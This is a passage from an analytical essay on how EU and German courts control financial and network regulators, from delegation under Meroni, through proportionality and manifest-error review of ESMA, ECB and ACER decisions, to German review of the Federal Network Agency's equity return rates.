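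Agencies have also gained influence that Meroni hardly restricts. ESMA and its sister agencies for banking and insurance draft technical standards, which the Commission then adopts with limited freedom to change them. They also issue guidelines that are not legally binding. Simoncini points out that regulators and companies still find these hard to ignore, since they may have to justify any departure, and an agency may publish the names of those who do not comply. Courts provide only incomplete protection against such guidelines. In a 2021 case brought by the French banking federation, the Court of Justice agreed to review the validity of banking guidelines at a national court's request, but confirmed that a direct action for annulment is available only against acts intended to have binding legal effects.

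### Banco Popular

The day after the ESMA ruling, Repasi (2014), in *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, considered its consequences for another proposed agency, which became the Single Resolution Board. The Board decides how to handle large failing banks in the euro area. "Resolution" means restructuring or selling a failing bank in an orderly way to keep its essential services running, often with losses for its shareholders and some creditors.

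On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank found that Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, was failing or likely to fail after customers withdrew large deposits. The next day the EU's Single Resolution Board adopted a scheme that wiped out the shareholders and sold the bank to Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the scheme the same morning. Investors asked the EU's General Court, which hears most such cases first, to annul the board's decision. In 2022 the court held that they could challenge it but rejected their case.

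The Commission appealed, arguing that the board could not be sued over the scheme, and won in June 2024. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the board's scheme had no binding effect until the Commission approved it, so the Commission had to defend the sale in court rather than the board.

The judges based this partly on Meroni. They explained that an agency may not have broad discretion over the fundamental issues of a policy area, which involve reconciling aims that sometimes conflict. Resolving a bank involves such choices because it affects financial stability, governments' budgets, shareholders and creditors. The law avoids an unlawful transfer of responsibility by leaving the final assessment of those choices to the Commission and, on some points, the Council. They have 24 hours to object. If they do, the board normally has eight hours to change the scheme in line with their reasons.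 This gives them more control than the veto found insufficient in Meroni, because they can impose their own assessment as well as block the board's.

The Commission's control may still be limited in practice. It had only a few hours to consider Banco Popular, and approved the board's scheme and reasoning. Simoncini cites the legal scholar Brito Bastos, who criticised the General Court for letting the Commission refer to the board's reasons instead of giving full reasons of its own. The Court of Justice's ruling makes the Commission legally answerable, but an outsider still cannot tell from such a decision whether the Commission made the choice or merely confirmed it.

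Simoncini finds two models of accountability in the cases. ESMA may act alone under conditions fixed by law, whereas the board needs the Commission to share responsibility for its assessment. The choice of model should depend on how much discretion the agency has, but the Court has given little guidance on how to measure it. She proposes that judges drop the distinction between political and technical powers and accept an agency's discretion once the legislature has settled the priorities and policy choices. Legislation should then state who is responsible for what at each stage of a decision.

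In December 2025 the Court of Justice rejected the Latvian bank ABLV's argument that the Single Resolution Board had no power to decide against putting it into resolution. ABLV had lost the ability to make payments in dollars after the US Treasury proposed in February 2018 to designate it as a money-laundering concern. The European Central Bank found that the bank was failing or likely to fail, and the board decided that resolution was not necessary in the public interest. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025* (2026) explains that the 2024 findings apply only to schemes that put a bank into resolution. A refusal involves less discretion because the board does not have to choose any tools, and the refusal only ends the procedure, without imposing measures or committing money. The Single Resolution Board welcomed the confirmation that it can make such decisions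 without another institution's approval.

The distinction is workable, but it leaves a difficult judgement to the board alone. To refuse resolution on this ground, the board must decide what the public interest requires, and the Court treated that choice as discretionary in Banco Popular.

### Proposals to widen ESMA's powers

EU lawmakers are considering a large increase in ESMA's everyday powers. On 4 December 2025 the Commission proposed that ESMA should directly supervise major market infrastructure, including certain trading venues, clearing houses (which stand between buyers and sellers in case one defaults) and depositories (which hold securities), as Agence Europe's *European Commission presents a wide-ranging legislative package* reports. ESMA would also supervise all crypto-asset service providers. National regulators do most of this work today.

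The European Parliament and the Council, which must agree on the law, want different versions. Parliament's economic committee published draft reports on the package in June 2026. According to PwC Legal's *EU RegCORE Client Alert* (2026), these would go further than the Commission's proposal and give ESMA supervision of all clearing houses and depositories, as well as large asset managers. The Council set out the key elements of its narrower position on 9 October. The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) reports that ministers would move only the most significant cross-border trading venues and major clearing houses and depositories to ESMA. Only the most significant cross-border crypto companies would move immediately. A new executive board, with a chair and five independent members, would make decisions about the companies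 that ESMA supervises directly.

None of this is law yet. Formal negotiations cannot start until Parliament settles its position. In early November, the Council's compromise was still drawing criticism. Srinivasan (2026), in *Euronext-led industry group urges stronger ESMA powers in EU supervision reform*, reports that a group led by the stock exchange operator Euronext wanted stronger ESMA powers and a transition of no more than a year.

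Most of the proposed supervision looks compatible with Meroni. Checking whether a clearing house meets detailed statutory requirements is close to the "clearly defined executive powers" that Meroni allowed in 1958, and ESMA already supervises credit rating agencies directly. Other parts of the package may be more open to challenge. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025) describes a wider power for ESMA to issue "no-action letters" where applying a law would cause significant problems for market participants. These letters signal that regulators should not prioritise enforcing a rule for the time being. The more freely ESMA could decide when a rule should go unenforced, the more it would be revising the legislature's choices, so the conditions on that power would be very important.

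Some also want to give ESMA a competitiveness mandate, though *Competitiveness mandate for Esma faces uphill battle* (Thiruchelvam, 2026) describes Parliament as the last chance to secure one. If the mandate required ESMA to weigh financial stability against the growth of EU markets, it would have to reconcile conflicting aims, which is how the Court described broad discretion in Banco Popular. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by stating which aim comes first.

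## How closely do EU courts check decisions by agencies and the central bank?

The ESMA ruling was about whether an EU body may have a power. Companies can also challenge how a body has used a power it lawfully holds. The EU courts then apply proportionality, but they review the body's complex judgements only for manifest error and concentrate on its evidence and reasons. An agency or the European Central Bank (ECB) is therefore more likely to lose because its analysis has a gap than because judges disagree with its conclusion.

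### The Fedesa formula

In 1988 the Council banned farmers from fattening livestock with certain hormones. Fedesa, a federation of animal medicine manufacturers, and several companies challenged the ban. In its 1990 ruling the Court of Justice set out the version of proportionality that EU judges still use. A ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. If several measures would be appropriate, the authority must choose the least onerous one, and the disadvantages it causes must not be disproportionate to the aims.

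The Court then applied a much weaker test. The treaty made the Council politically responsible for agriculture, so judges would strike the ban down only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. The companies argued that the ban would create a black market, and that labels and public information would have reassured consumers at far less cost. The Court replied that a partial ban would need expensive checks that might not work. It held that since the Council had made no manifest error in judging the ban suitable, it was entitled to conclude that labelling would not be enough. The Court also found the aims important enough to justify even heavy losses for some traders.

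A challenger normally has the best chance at the necessity stage, but here that stage added almost nothing to the suitability test. The Court had deferred to ministers because of their political responsibility. EU judges have since given similar latitude to bodies that have expertise rather than political responsibility, including the ECB. They are stricter when a measure limits fundamental rights. One example in Young and de Búrca is Digital Rights Ireland (2014), where the Court struck down a law requiring telecoms companies to store records of their customers' communications for up to two years.

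### What the body still has to show

In 1991 the Court of Justice held that procedural duties matter more when a body has wide discretion and judges can review its technical conclusions only lightly. A Munich university had wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope free of customs duty, and the European Commission had refused because it thought a European instrument was just as good. The Court ruled for the university. It held that the Commission had to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the university's side and give adequate reasons. The Commission had relied on a group of experts, but nothing showed that they knew the scientific fields in which the university worked.

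The Tetra Laval case defined the duty to have good evidence more precisely. In 2001 the Commission blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, whose Tetra Pak business dominated carton packaging, and Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission's case depended on a forecast that drinks producers would move from cartons to plastic and that Tetra would use its hold over carton customers to sell them Sidel's machines.

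The General Court annulled the decision. The Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had replaced its economic assessment with their own, and lost in 2005. The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion. These checks are especially important for forecasts, where the links between cause and effect are hard to establish. The Commission had predicted more growth in plastic milk packaging than the evidence supported. The courts also faulted it for refusing to consider Tetra's promise not to offer carton machines and Sidel's machines together.

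EU judges apply the same demands to the ECB's bank supervision. In July 2020 the General Court decided its first four cases on fines the ECB had imposed as supervisor. It upheld as proportionate a €1.6 million fine on a bank that had bought back its own shares without permission, according to Agence Europe's *First General Court judgments on pecuniary penalties imposed by ECB*. It annulled the fines on three companies in the Crédit Agricole group because the ECB had not adequately explained how it had set the amounts.

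### Pfizer and the antibiotic ban

Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. One of these was virginiamycin, which by the late 1990s only Pfizer produced. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. Virginiamycin is closely related to drugs that doctors wanted to keep for infections that no longer responded to other antibiotics.

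Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998 and asked the EU to do the same. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish evidence and advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In December the Council banned it anyway, along with three other antibiotics. Pfizer sued, and the General Court upheld the ban in 2002.

The judges started from the precautionary principle, which allows EU institutions to act against a risk before scientists have established whether it is real or how serious it is. The Council could act without proof that virginiamycin was harming anyone, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. It needed a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed, and the data available at the time had to adequately support the suspected risk.

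Pfizer relied heavily on the committee's advice. The court held that the Council could depart from it, because a scientific committee has expertise but no political responsibility for protecting the public. The Council had to justify its departure with reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the committee's opinion. It could use parts of the committee's analysis and still reject the conclusion. The judges went through the studies in detail and found that the Council could reasonably think the link between animal feed and resistance in humans had a proper scientific basis.

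On proportionality, Pfizer argued that the main problem was the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine, and that the Council should have waited for further research. The court applied the "manifestly inappropriate" test and held that the Council could address one source of resistance before the others, and did not have to wait for more research. Farmers could also manage without these additives, as Swedish farmers had since 1986.

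Pfizer got a far more thorough hearing than Fedesa had, but the court still asked whether the Council could reasonably have reached its view. A company can lose under that test even with respectable experts on its side, as Pfizer did. Later in 2002 the same court showed that precaution has limits when it annulled the Commission's withdrawal of several slimming drugs from the market, partly because no new scientific data had appeared since the Commission last allowed them. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment, but on the ground that the Commission had no power to withdraw the drugs.

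### Crédit Lyonnais and the limit on review

Judges who check whether evidence can support a conclusion may end up deciding the question for themselves. The Court of Justice's *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023) shows how the EU courts distinguish between the two.

The dispute was about the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures (broadly, its assets and commitments). For example, a bank with €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of exposures has a ratio of 4%. If its supervisor lets it leave out €20 billion of very safe exposures, the ratio rises to 5% even though the bank has raised no new capital.

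French banks must pass part of the deposits in certain state-regulated savings accounts to a public institution, the Caisse des dépôts. EU rules allowed the ECB to let banks leave the resulting claims on the Caisse out of the ratio. The ECB at first refused to do this for six French banks, but the court annulled the refusals for legal errors and manifest errors of assessment, as Retail Banker International reported. In a new decision in May 2019, the ECB let one Crédit Agricole subsidiary, Crédit Lyonnais, exclude only 66% of these claims, but let the rest of the group exclude all of them.

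The ECB reasoned that savers could withdraw their money at any time, while the Caisse would repay the bank only after a delay, which Crédit Lyonnais put at ten days. In a panic, the bank might have to sell assets cheaply to cover the gap, though the ECB accepted that the risk was low. Crédit Lyonnais had a high and growing share of these deposits, and the group's mutual guarantee did not protect it.

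In 2021 the General Court annulled the 2019 decision as well. It thought savers were unlikely to rush to withdraw money that the French state guaranteed, since they treat these accounts as a safe place in a crisis. It added that the ECB's example of sudden withdrawals in recent banking crises involved a different kind of deposit.

The Court of Justice reversed that ruling. The lower court had not found that the ECB got any fact wrong or overlooked a relevant one. It had considered the same features of the accounts but given more weight to their safety than to how easily savers could empty them. To annul the decision, it had to show that the ECB's view was manifestly wrong, but it had shown only that another view was possible. The Court of Justice then decided the case itself and confirmed the ECB's refusal to exclude the other 34% (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the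 Court in Case C-389/21 P*, 2023).

The ruling gives the ECB wide discretion, because very few exposures carry no risk and a supervisor can nearly always find a reason to refuse an exemption. But the legislature had chosen to leave the decision to the supervisor and could reverse that choice, as it did less than three weeks after the ECB's decision. Under the amended rule, which applied from June 2021, banks could exclude such claims without permission.

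### Aquind and the boards of appeal

Some EU agencies have an internal board of appeal, made up of lawyers and technical experts, which hears challenges before they reach the courts.

Aquind, a British company, planned an electricity cable between England and France. It asked for an exemption from EU rules, including those on how the owner of a cable may use its revenue. To get one, it had to show that the investment was too risky to go ahead without an exemption. The French and British regulators could not agree, so the request went to ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators. ACER refused in June 2018. Its board of appeal upheld the refusal four months later, after checking ACER's technical assessment only for manifest error.

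The EU courts held that the board should have conducted a full review. In its summary of the 2023 judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU explains that judges review complex assessments lightly, but that a board with experience in the energy sector should not limit its review in the same way. If it did, a company would get only a "limited review of a limited review", which would not protect its rights effectively. The UK's Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about the Competition Appeal Tribunal in the Sky case. The statute in that case required the tribunal to apply ordinary judicial review principles, whereas the ACER legislation did not limit the board to checking for manifest errors.

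Aquind's victory led to neither a favourable decision nor compensation. According to the General Court's *Aquind v ACER* (2025), the board reopened the case in February 2021, after the UK had left the EU's single market, and decided that it no longer had power over a cable to Britain. Aquind then sought compensation, including lost profits that it put at about £130 million a year from electricity transmission alone. The General Court rejected the claim in June 2025. It thought the board's mistake was understandable, because the legislation had not made clear how closely the board should review decisions, and therefore not serious enough to make the EU liable.

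The principle has helped other companies too. When Poland's gas network operator complained about the board's review, the General Court (2023) found its action manifestly well-founded. The board must also explain its own choices. In September 2024 the General Court partly annulled a board decision on a method for sharing costs because, according to the Court of Justice of the EU, the board had not given sufficient reasons for one of the technical methods it chose.

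However, many of ACER's most important decisions never reach the board. Two General Court rulings of June 2025 excluded acts of general application from the board's jurisdiction (Burelli 2026, *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market*), so the expert review Aquind won does not cover rules that affect the whole market. A company that objects to such a rule must go straight to the EU courts and satisfy their stricter conditions for bringing a case. Burelli thinks this leaves significant gaps in the protection of private parties.

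### Gauweiler and the first bond-buying plan

The most serious dispute over EU proportionality review was about the ECB's purchases of government bonds. The treaties put the ECB in charge of monetary policy for the euro area but leave economic policy mainly to national governments. The case note *Making sense of the “incomprehensible”* suggests that the ECB's founders wanted it to act freely in monetary policy but have almost no role in economic policy. The treaties also forbid the ECB to finance governments by buying bonds directly from them, though it may buy bonds from investors who already hold them.

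In September 2012, when investors doubted that the euro would survive, the ECB announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of countries in rescue programmes, with no limit fixed in advance. The announcement calmed the markets, and the ECB never bought any bonds under the plan. Peter Gauweiler, a conservative German politician, complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the ECB was making economic policy. Several groups made the same complaint, one with more than 11,000 supporters.

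In 2014, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court referred a question to the Court of Justice for the first time, and made clear that it doubted the European Central Bank's (ECB) bond-buying plan was lawful. In *Peter Gauweiler and Others v Deutscher Bundestag* (2015), Italy's government argued that the Court of Justice should not answer, because the German court did not accept that the answer would bind it. The Court of Justice replied that such rulings do bind the national court, and upheld the plan. It gave the ECB broad discretion because the plan involved technical choices and complex forecasts, but required the ECB to use its expertise with care and to give reasons. The German court accepted the result in 2016, with reservations.

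### Weiss and a much larger programme

In March 2015 the ECB and the national central banks began buying government bonds to raise inflation, which had fallen well below their target of just under 2%. The Court of Justice's *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018) puts the planned purchases at €60 billion a month, including those under two related programmes. By November 2019 the central banks had bought about €2.1 trillion of public sector bonds. Gauweiler sued again, as did several others, including the economist Bernd Lucke.

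The Court of Justice upheld this programme too, finding that it was within the ECB's mandate and proportionate. On suitability, it accepted the ECB's evidence that large bond purchases can raise inflation. On necessity, it noted that interest rates were already about as low as they could go and that purchases of private assets had not been enough. The programme also had limits, including a cap on the share of each bond issue that the central banks could buy.

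The Court examined the balancing stage only superficially. It said that the ECB had weighed the interests involved and avoided manifestly disproportionate disadvantages, but the disadvantage it discussed was the risk of losses for the central banks. It did not weigh the programme's effects on savers, house prices or government budgets. In its view, a measure with a monetary aim remained monetary policy even if the ECB had foreseen and accepted its economic side effects.

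### The German court refuses to follow

On 5 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held, by seven votes to one, that the ruling in Weiss did not bind Germany. It called the EU court's proportionality review incomprehensible and objectively arbitrary. The German court had long reserved the right to disregard EU acts that plainly exceeded the EU's powers, but had never used it before.

The German judges reasoned that buying government bonds on this scale is bound to affect the economy as well as inflation. If a court accepts the ECB's stated aim, ignores the economic effects and looks only for manifest errors, the ECB can in practice set the limits of its own mandate. The judges therefore wanted the ECB to weigh the expected benefit for inflation against the effects on savers, tenants, homeowners and pension schemes. They also worried that cheap borrowing would weaken governments' budget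 discipline and keep unviable companies in business.

The judges found that the ECB had not shown that it had done the weighing that proportionality requires. They did not find that the programme was disproportionate, or that it amounted to illegal financing of governments. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB adopted a new decision explaining why the programme was proportionate.

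### Which court had the better argument?

The German court had a point about the missing balance. The recitals to the ECB's 2015 decision, which the Court of Justice quotes in Weiss, describe the programme as proportionate but mention only its expected effects on inflation, credit and spending, not on savers or house prices. The Court of Justice could have asked for more without judging the economics itself, since it already required institutions to examine all the relevant facts. The ECB's independence strengthens the argument, because voters cannot remove its governors if they dislike the side effects. The German court had reasoned similarly about bank supervisors a year earlier.

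The German court's finding that the EU court's Weiss judgment was arbitrary is much harder to defend. EU judges had used the manifest error test for decades, and they often do not reach the balancing stage. The German judges treated their own stricter version of proportionality as if all of Europe shared it. Unusually, they also used proportionality to help decide whether the EU had the power to act. The EU treaty applies proportionality to how the EU uses its powers, and has a separate principle for whether it has them. The German court's defenders can reply that no other method works well when a single measure belongs to both monetary and economic policy.

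The case also raised the question of who should decide whether an ECB programme is lawful. If every national constitutional court could reject a ruling of the Court of Justice, a programme might be lawful in Portugal and unlawful in Germany, and a single monetary policy would be impossible. Dermine, in *The Ruling of the Bundesverfassungsgericht in PSPP*, agrees with a newspaper columnist who wrote that the German court had "set a bomb under the EU legal order". The German court answered that the EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and that if the Court of Justice does not enforce those limits, someone else has to. That argument would justify the German court's intervention if the Court of Justice had stopped reviewing the ECB altogether, but in Weiss the Court of Justice had reviewed each part of the programme, although too gently.

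### How the dispute ended

The ECB kept buying bonds and avoided answering the German court directly. In June 2020 its Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of the purchases and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. In early July the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank continued to take part in the purchases.

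Gauweiler and others asked the Federal Constitutional Court to enforce its judgment, arguing that the ECB's explanation was inadequate. In spring 2021 the court rejected their applications as inadmissible, adding that the government and parliament had room to judge for themselves whether the ECB had done enough. The German judges had criticised the Court of Justice for reviewing the ECB too lightly, but they did not examine the ECB's new assessment closely themselves. As in the Tesco case, a body that had lost because it had not made a proper assessment then made one and kept its policy.

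In June 2021 the European Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany for breaching the primacy of EU law. It closed them that December, after the German government formally recognised that primacy and promised to use all the means it had to prevent another breach, although it could promise little on behalf of an independent court. The Court of Justice did not change its approach. In its 2023 Crédit Lyonnais judgment, it cited Weiss twice, once for the rule that judges must not substitute their own assessment and once for the duty to examine all the relevant facts.

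## How does German constitutional law check regulators?

German constitutional law checks a regulator in two ways. Anyone whose rights the regulator may have infringed can take it to court, and the regulator's power must be traceable to the voters. In recent years Germany has loosened political control over its main economic regulator, partly on the argument that judges can make up for the loss. That argument is open to doubt because judges give the regulator considerable discretion on economic questions.

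The regulator is the Federal Network Agency, which oversees electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways. Most of the cases below are about it.

### Full review and its exceptions

Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, gives people access to a court if they claim that a public authority has violated their rights. The Federal Constitutional Court reads this as a guarantee of effective protection, so judges must normally check both the law and the facts in full, without being bound by the authority's findings.

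Full review extends to vague statutory terms. In the restaurant example, a German court would decide for itself whether the cracked drain posed "an imminent risk to health". In South Yorkshire Transport, the House of Lords largely left the regulator to decide what counted as "a substantial part of the United Kingdom", but a German court would ordinarily have decided that itself too.

If the conditions for acting are met, the authority often has discretion (*Ermessen*) about what to do, such as whether to close the kitchen or order a repair. Courts then check whether it stayed within its legal limits, which include proportionality. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) goes further and lets the authority make the final decision on whether the conditions are met. This is an exception to full review and needs special justification.

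The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2011) explained the justification in a case about a mobile phone company. The Network Agency had found that the company held significant market power over calls to its own customers, since other networks can reach them only through its network. In August 2006 the agency ordered the company to give other networks access and to get its access fees approved in advance. A court in Cologne annulled the fee approval requirement. The Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for such disputes, restored it in 2008, holding that the agency had a margin of assessment in defining the market and judging how competitive it was. The company complained that this denied it effective protection.

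On 8 December 2011 the Constitutional Court declined to take up the complaint. It confirmed that a margin of assessment must have a basis in statute, either stated expressly or sufficiently clear from interpretation. Authorities and courts may not create one themselves, because they would be moving the constitutional boundary between their own powers. Parliament needs a weighty reason to exempt a decision from full review, and it may not undermine judicial protection by granting margins that are too numerous or too broad.

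The telecoms statute met these conditions. It expressly gave the agency a margin in choosing which markets needed regulation, which required predicting whether a market would become competitive in the longer run and whether ordinary competition law would be enough. The judges accepted that nobody can label every part of such a forecast right or wrong. But the express words covered only the choice of markets, and the courts extended the margin to the whole market analysis by interpretation. Judges therefore keep some freedom even though the margin must have a statutory basis.

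The Constitutional Court said that, within the margin, judges must still check that the agency followed the correct procedure, understood the legal terms correctly, and established the relevant facts completely and accurately. They must also check that its assessment follows generally accepted standards and is not arbitrary. These checks resemble what the EU courts required of the Commission in Tetra Laval.

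### Regulatory discretion

Once the agency has decided that a market needs regulation, it chooses which duties to impose. The telecoms statute listed seven factors for it to consider when it ordered a company to open its network. The Federal Administrative Court thought that weighing these factors was inseparable from choosing the duty, and treated the whole exercise as "regulatory discretion" (*Regulierungsermessen*). It modelled this on planning law, where an authority that decides the route of a road has to balance many interests at once. Courts check regulatory discretion for four errors:

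- The agency did not weigh the interests at all.
- It left out an interest that it should have considered in the circumstances.
- It misjudged the importance of an interest.
- It struck a balance that was out of proportion to the objective weight of the interests.

Suppose the agency orders a phone company to let rivals install equipment in its buildings. If it imposes the duty only because it imposed the same duty on another company last year, it fails to weigh the interests at all. If it never asks whether the buildings have room, it leaves out a relevant interest. If it knows they are full but treats this as a minor inconvenience, it misjudges the importance of the problem. If it makes the company remove its own equipment to save a rival a trivial sum, the balance is disproportionate.

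The Competition Commission lost the Tesco case because it made the second error. The fourth resembles the last stage of the proportionality test, but none of the four is expressly a failure to choose the mildest measure that would work.

Companies can also rely directly on Article 12 of the Basic Law, which protects the freedom to carry on an occupation. In the mobile case, the Constitutional Court called the interference considerable, because the company had to deal with its rivals and could no longer set its own fees. The judges still found the order proportionate. They reasoned that the company's own customers benefited from being reachable, that the approved fees would cover the costs of an efficient provider, and that the company lost only the chance of lucrative business at the expense of other networks' customers. The judges did not discuss in their brief reasons whether a milder order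 would have worked.

The agency does not win every case. In January 2009 the Federal Administrative Court annulled part of another order the agency had made in September 2006.

### How much should a network owner earn?

The longest-running dispute over the agency's room for judgement is about how much electricity networks may earn. Households cannot choose their local network, so the agency caps each network's earnings. The cap includes a return on equity, the money the owners have put in, at a rate the agency sets in advance for five-year periods. On €1 billion of equity, raising the rate by half a percentage point adds €5 million a year to customers' bills.

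Under government rules, the rate could not exceed a safe base rate plus an appropriate supplement for risk. The base rate was the ten-year average yield on German bonds. The agency estimated the supplement with the capital asset pricing model, multiplying the extra return that shares have historically earned over bonds by a factor for how risky network companies are compared with shares in general. The agency must choose which countries to include, how far back to go and which kind of average to take, and each choice changes the result.

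Energy cases go to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf and then to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The operators have won twice in Düsseldorf and lost both times on appeal.

| Period | New installations | Older installations | Düsseldorf court | Federal Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (electricity and gas) | 6.91% | 5.12% | Set the rates aside in 2018 | Restored them in 2019 |
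| Fourth (electricity) | 5.07% | 3.51% | Set the rates aside in 2023 | Restored them in 2024 |

In the first round, many operators sued for higher rates, and the Düsseldorf court picked 29 test cases and appointed experts. It accepted the agency's model and data, but held that the agency should have checked the result against other methods, because interest rates after the financial crisis were so unusual that historical averages might be misleading. The experts' cross-checks suggested that the agency's rate did not adequately reflect the market.

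In *Eigenkapitalzinssatz II* (2019), the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) reversed that ruling. It held that a court can object to the agency's choice of method only if the method is unsuitable from the outset or another is so clearly superior that choosing anything else would be incompatible with the law. Even a historically unique financial market did not by itself oblige the agency to check its result by other methods. The court upheld the rates again in *Eigenkapitalzinssatz III* (2020), and the Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint in July 2021.

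By then the agency was working on the next period. The base rate had fallen from 2.49% to 0.74%, and in July 2021 the agency proposed 4.59% for new installations and 3.03% for older ones. In *Gutachten zur Festlegung der Eigenkapitalzinssätze für Gas- und Stromnetzbetreiber*, a report for the green energy supplier LichtBlick and an industry association, Wein (2021) argued that the rates should go no higher. Network operators wanted higher rates. In October the agency added 0.395 percentage points to the risk supplement because the unusually low base rate might have made its estimate too low. This raised the rate for new installations to 4.13% after tax, or 5.07% before tax.

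The Düsseldorf court again demanded a cross-check because it thought the increase offset only a fraction of the fall in the base rate and the German figures had diverged from those of foreign regulators. In *Eigenkapitalzinssatz V* (2024), the Federal Court of Justice held that the agency needed to run one only if there were concrete signs that its result was unlawful, such as a shortage of capital. It found none, and noted that annual investment by the long-distance electricity networks had grown from €1.1 billion in 2013 to €4.7 billion in 2021. The German rate also lay within the European range, which was 3.22% to 8.08% after tax in one expert report and 3.74% to 8.7% in another.

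Neither piece of evidence is strong. The operators were still earning the older, higher rates during those years, so their investment does not show that the new rate was high enough. The 4.13% rate is also in the bottom fifth of both ranges. The agency had a fair answer on the second point, since foreign systems have different rules on costs and risks, and comparing single figures can mislead. But the operators had to show that no lawful method could have produced the rate, or something close to that, not merely that it looked low.

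The Federal Court of Justice also defended its restraint in principle. A complex economic analysis can have hundreds or even thousands of steps, many of which have no scientifically prescribed answer. If judges had to review every step in full, the court reasoned, regulation would become impossible, and judges who chose between lawful methods would be making the decision instead of reviewing it. This argument is persuasive for any single step but less so for the total, because an agency that makes a hundred defensible choices in the same direction can reach a result that few experts would defend. The court addresses this problem by also requiring the agency to react to concrete signs that the final figure is wrong.

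Because the agency has this freedom, the court requires it to give plausible and exhaustive reasons, and reviews only the reasons in its decision. The agency must answer objections raised in the consultation and those it should have seen for itself, but not every conceivable objection. As in *Tesco*, a regulator cannot make up for a poorly reasoned decision with new arguments in court. In *Eigenkapitalzinssatz VI* (2025), the court upheld the rate for gas networks too.

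### When scientists do not know

Judges also hold back where the science is unsettled. The classic case is about a nuclear power station planned at Wyhl, a village on the Rhine. The state of Baden-Württemberg licensed the first stage of construction in 1975, and neighbours sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authority could grant a licence only if the operator had taken the precautions that the state of science and technology required. The parties disagreed about, among other things, how much radiation would reach people living nearby.

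In December 1985 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the licence. It held that the Act makes the licensing authority responsible for investigating and assessing the risk, which includes choosing between competing scientific opinions. The court said judges should check whether the authority had enough information and made sufficiently cautious assumptions, but should not replace its assessment with their own. The authority had to consider every tenable scientific view, not only the majority's, and take account of possible harm that science could neither confirm nor rule out. The station was never built, mainly because of public opposition.

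These duties can decide a case. In 1998 the same court upheld the annulment of a licence for the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, which had already been built, because the authority had not properly investigated the earthquake risk. A neighbour could win by showing that the investigation was inadequate, even without being able to persuade judges that the reactor was too dangerous.

The Constitutional Court dealt with a different kind of uncertainty in October 2018. Authorities had refused permits for wind turbines because red kites, a protected bird of prey, might fly into them. The law barred turbines that would significantly increase the risk of killing the birds, but ecologists had no agreed method for telling whether a turbine would do so. The administrative courts accepted the authorities' assessments as tenable, and the wind companies complained that this breached Article 19(4).

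The Constitutional Court ruled against the companies. It held that judges must investigate as far as the science allows. If that leaves the question open, they may rely on the authority's view as long as it is plausible and comes from an adequate method. In 2011 the court had left open whether judges could ever stop short of full review without a statutory basis. It now explained that the authority needs no margin of assessment in such a case, because a lack of knowledge, rather than a legal rule, limits the review. Courts therefore return to full review once scientists find an answer, whereas a statutory margin lasts until parliament repeals it.

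The court also held that parliament may not indefinitely leave authorities and judges to decide without established scientific knowledge. Parliament must provide standards, or at least arrange for someone to develop them. In 2022 it wrote standard distances into the nature conservation law. If a turbine stands within 500 metres of a red kite's nest, the law now presumes a significantly higher risk to the birds.

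In both the Wyhl and red kite cases, doubt helped the authority, provided that it had investigated properly. This does not always favour caution, since the authority had granted permission at Wyhl and refused it in the red kite case.

### Authority has to come from the people

The other constitutional check concerns who controls the regulator. Article 20 of the Basic Law provides that all state authority comes from the people. *Unabhängigkeit der Bundesnetzagentur* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the research service of the German parliament, describes two ways of meeting this requirement. The first is through appointments, since voters elect parliament, parliament chooses the chancellor, and ministers appoint officials. The second is through the content of decisions, since officials must apply parliament's statutes and follow the instructions of a minister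 who answers to parliament. Officials at an independent regulator are still appointed in this way and bound by statute, but they are exempt from some or all ministerial instructions.

The Constitutional Court accepted gaps in this chain in a 2002 case about two public water boards in North Rhine-Westphalia. The boards manage the rivers Emscher and Lippe, and their members include towns and companies. State law gave the boards' employees seats on the governing bodies, although the employees' representatives did not owe their positions to voters. The court upheld this arrangement, holding that bodies outside the ordinary state administration do not need an unbroken chain of appointments as long as parliament defines their tasks and powers clearly enough by statute and officials with democratic authority supervise them.

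This helps independent regulators only up to a point. The court saw the boards as a form of self-government, in which the people affected help to run their own affairs, whereas electricity customers do not run the Network Agency. The court also relied on the boards being supervised, and a regulator loses that supervision when ministers may no longer instruct it.

The 2019 banking union judgment dealt more directly with the problem because it concerned supervisors who are independent by design. The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge to them. The research service explains that the safeguards the court required in return for their independence can include effective judicial review and special rights of control for parliament. The court acknowledged that reports to parliament do not fully replace political control, but they do let politicians judge what a supervisor is doing and have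 its decisions tested in court. Similar worries about too little control over an independent body lay behind the 2020 ruling on the ECB's bond purchases.

### The EU ruling and the 2023 reform

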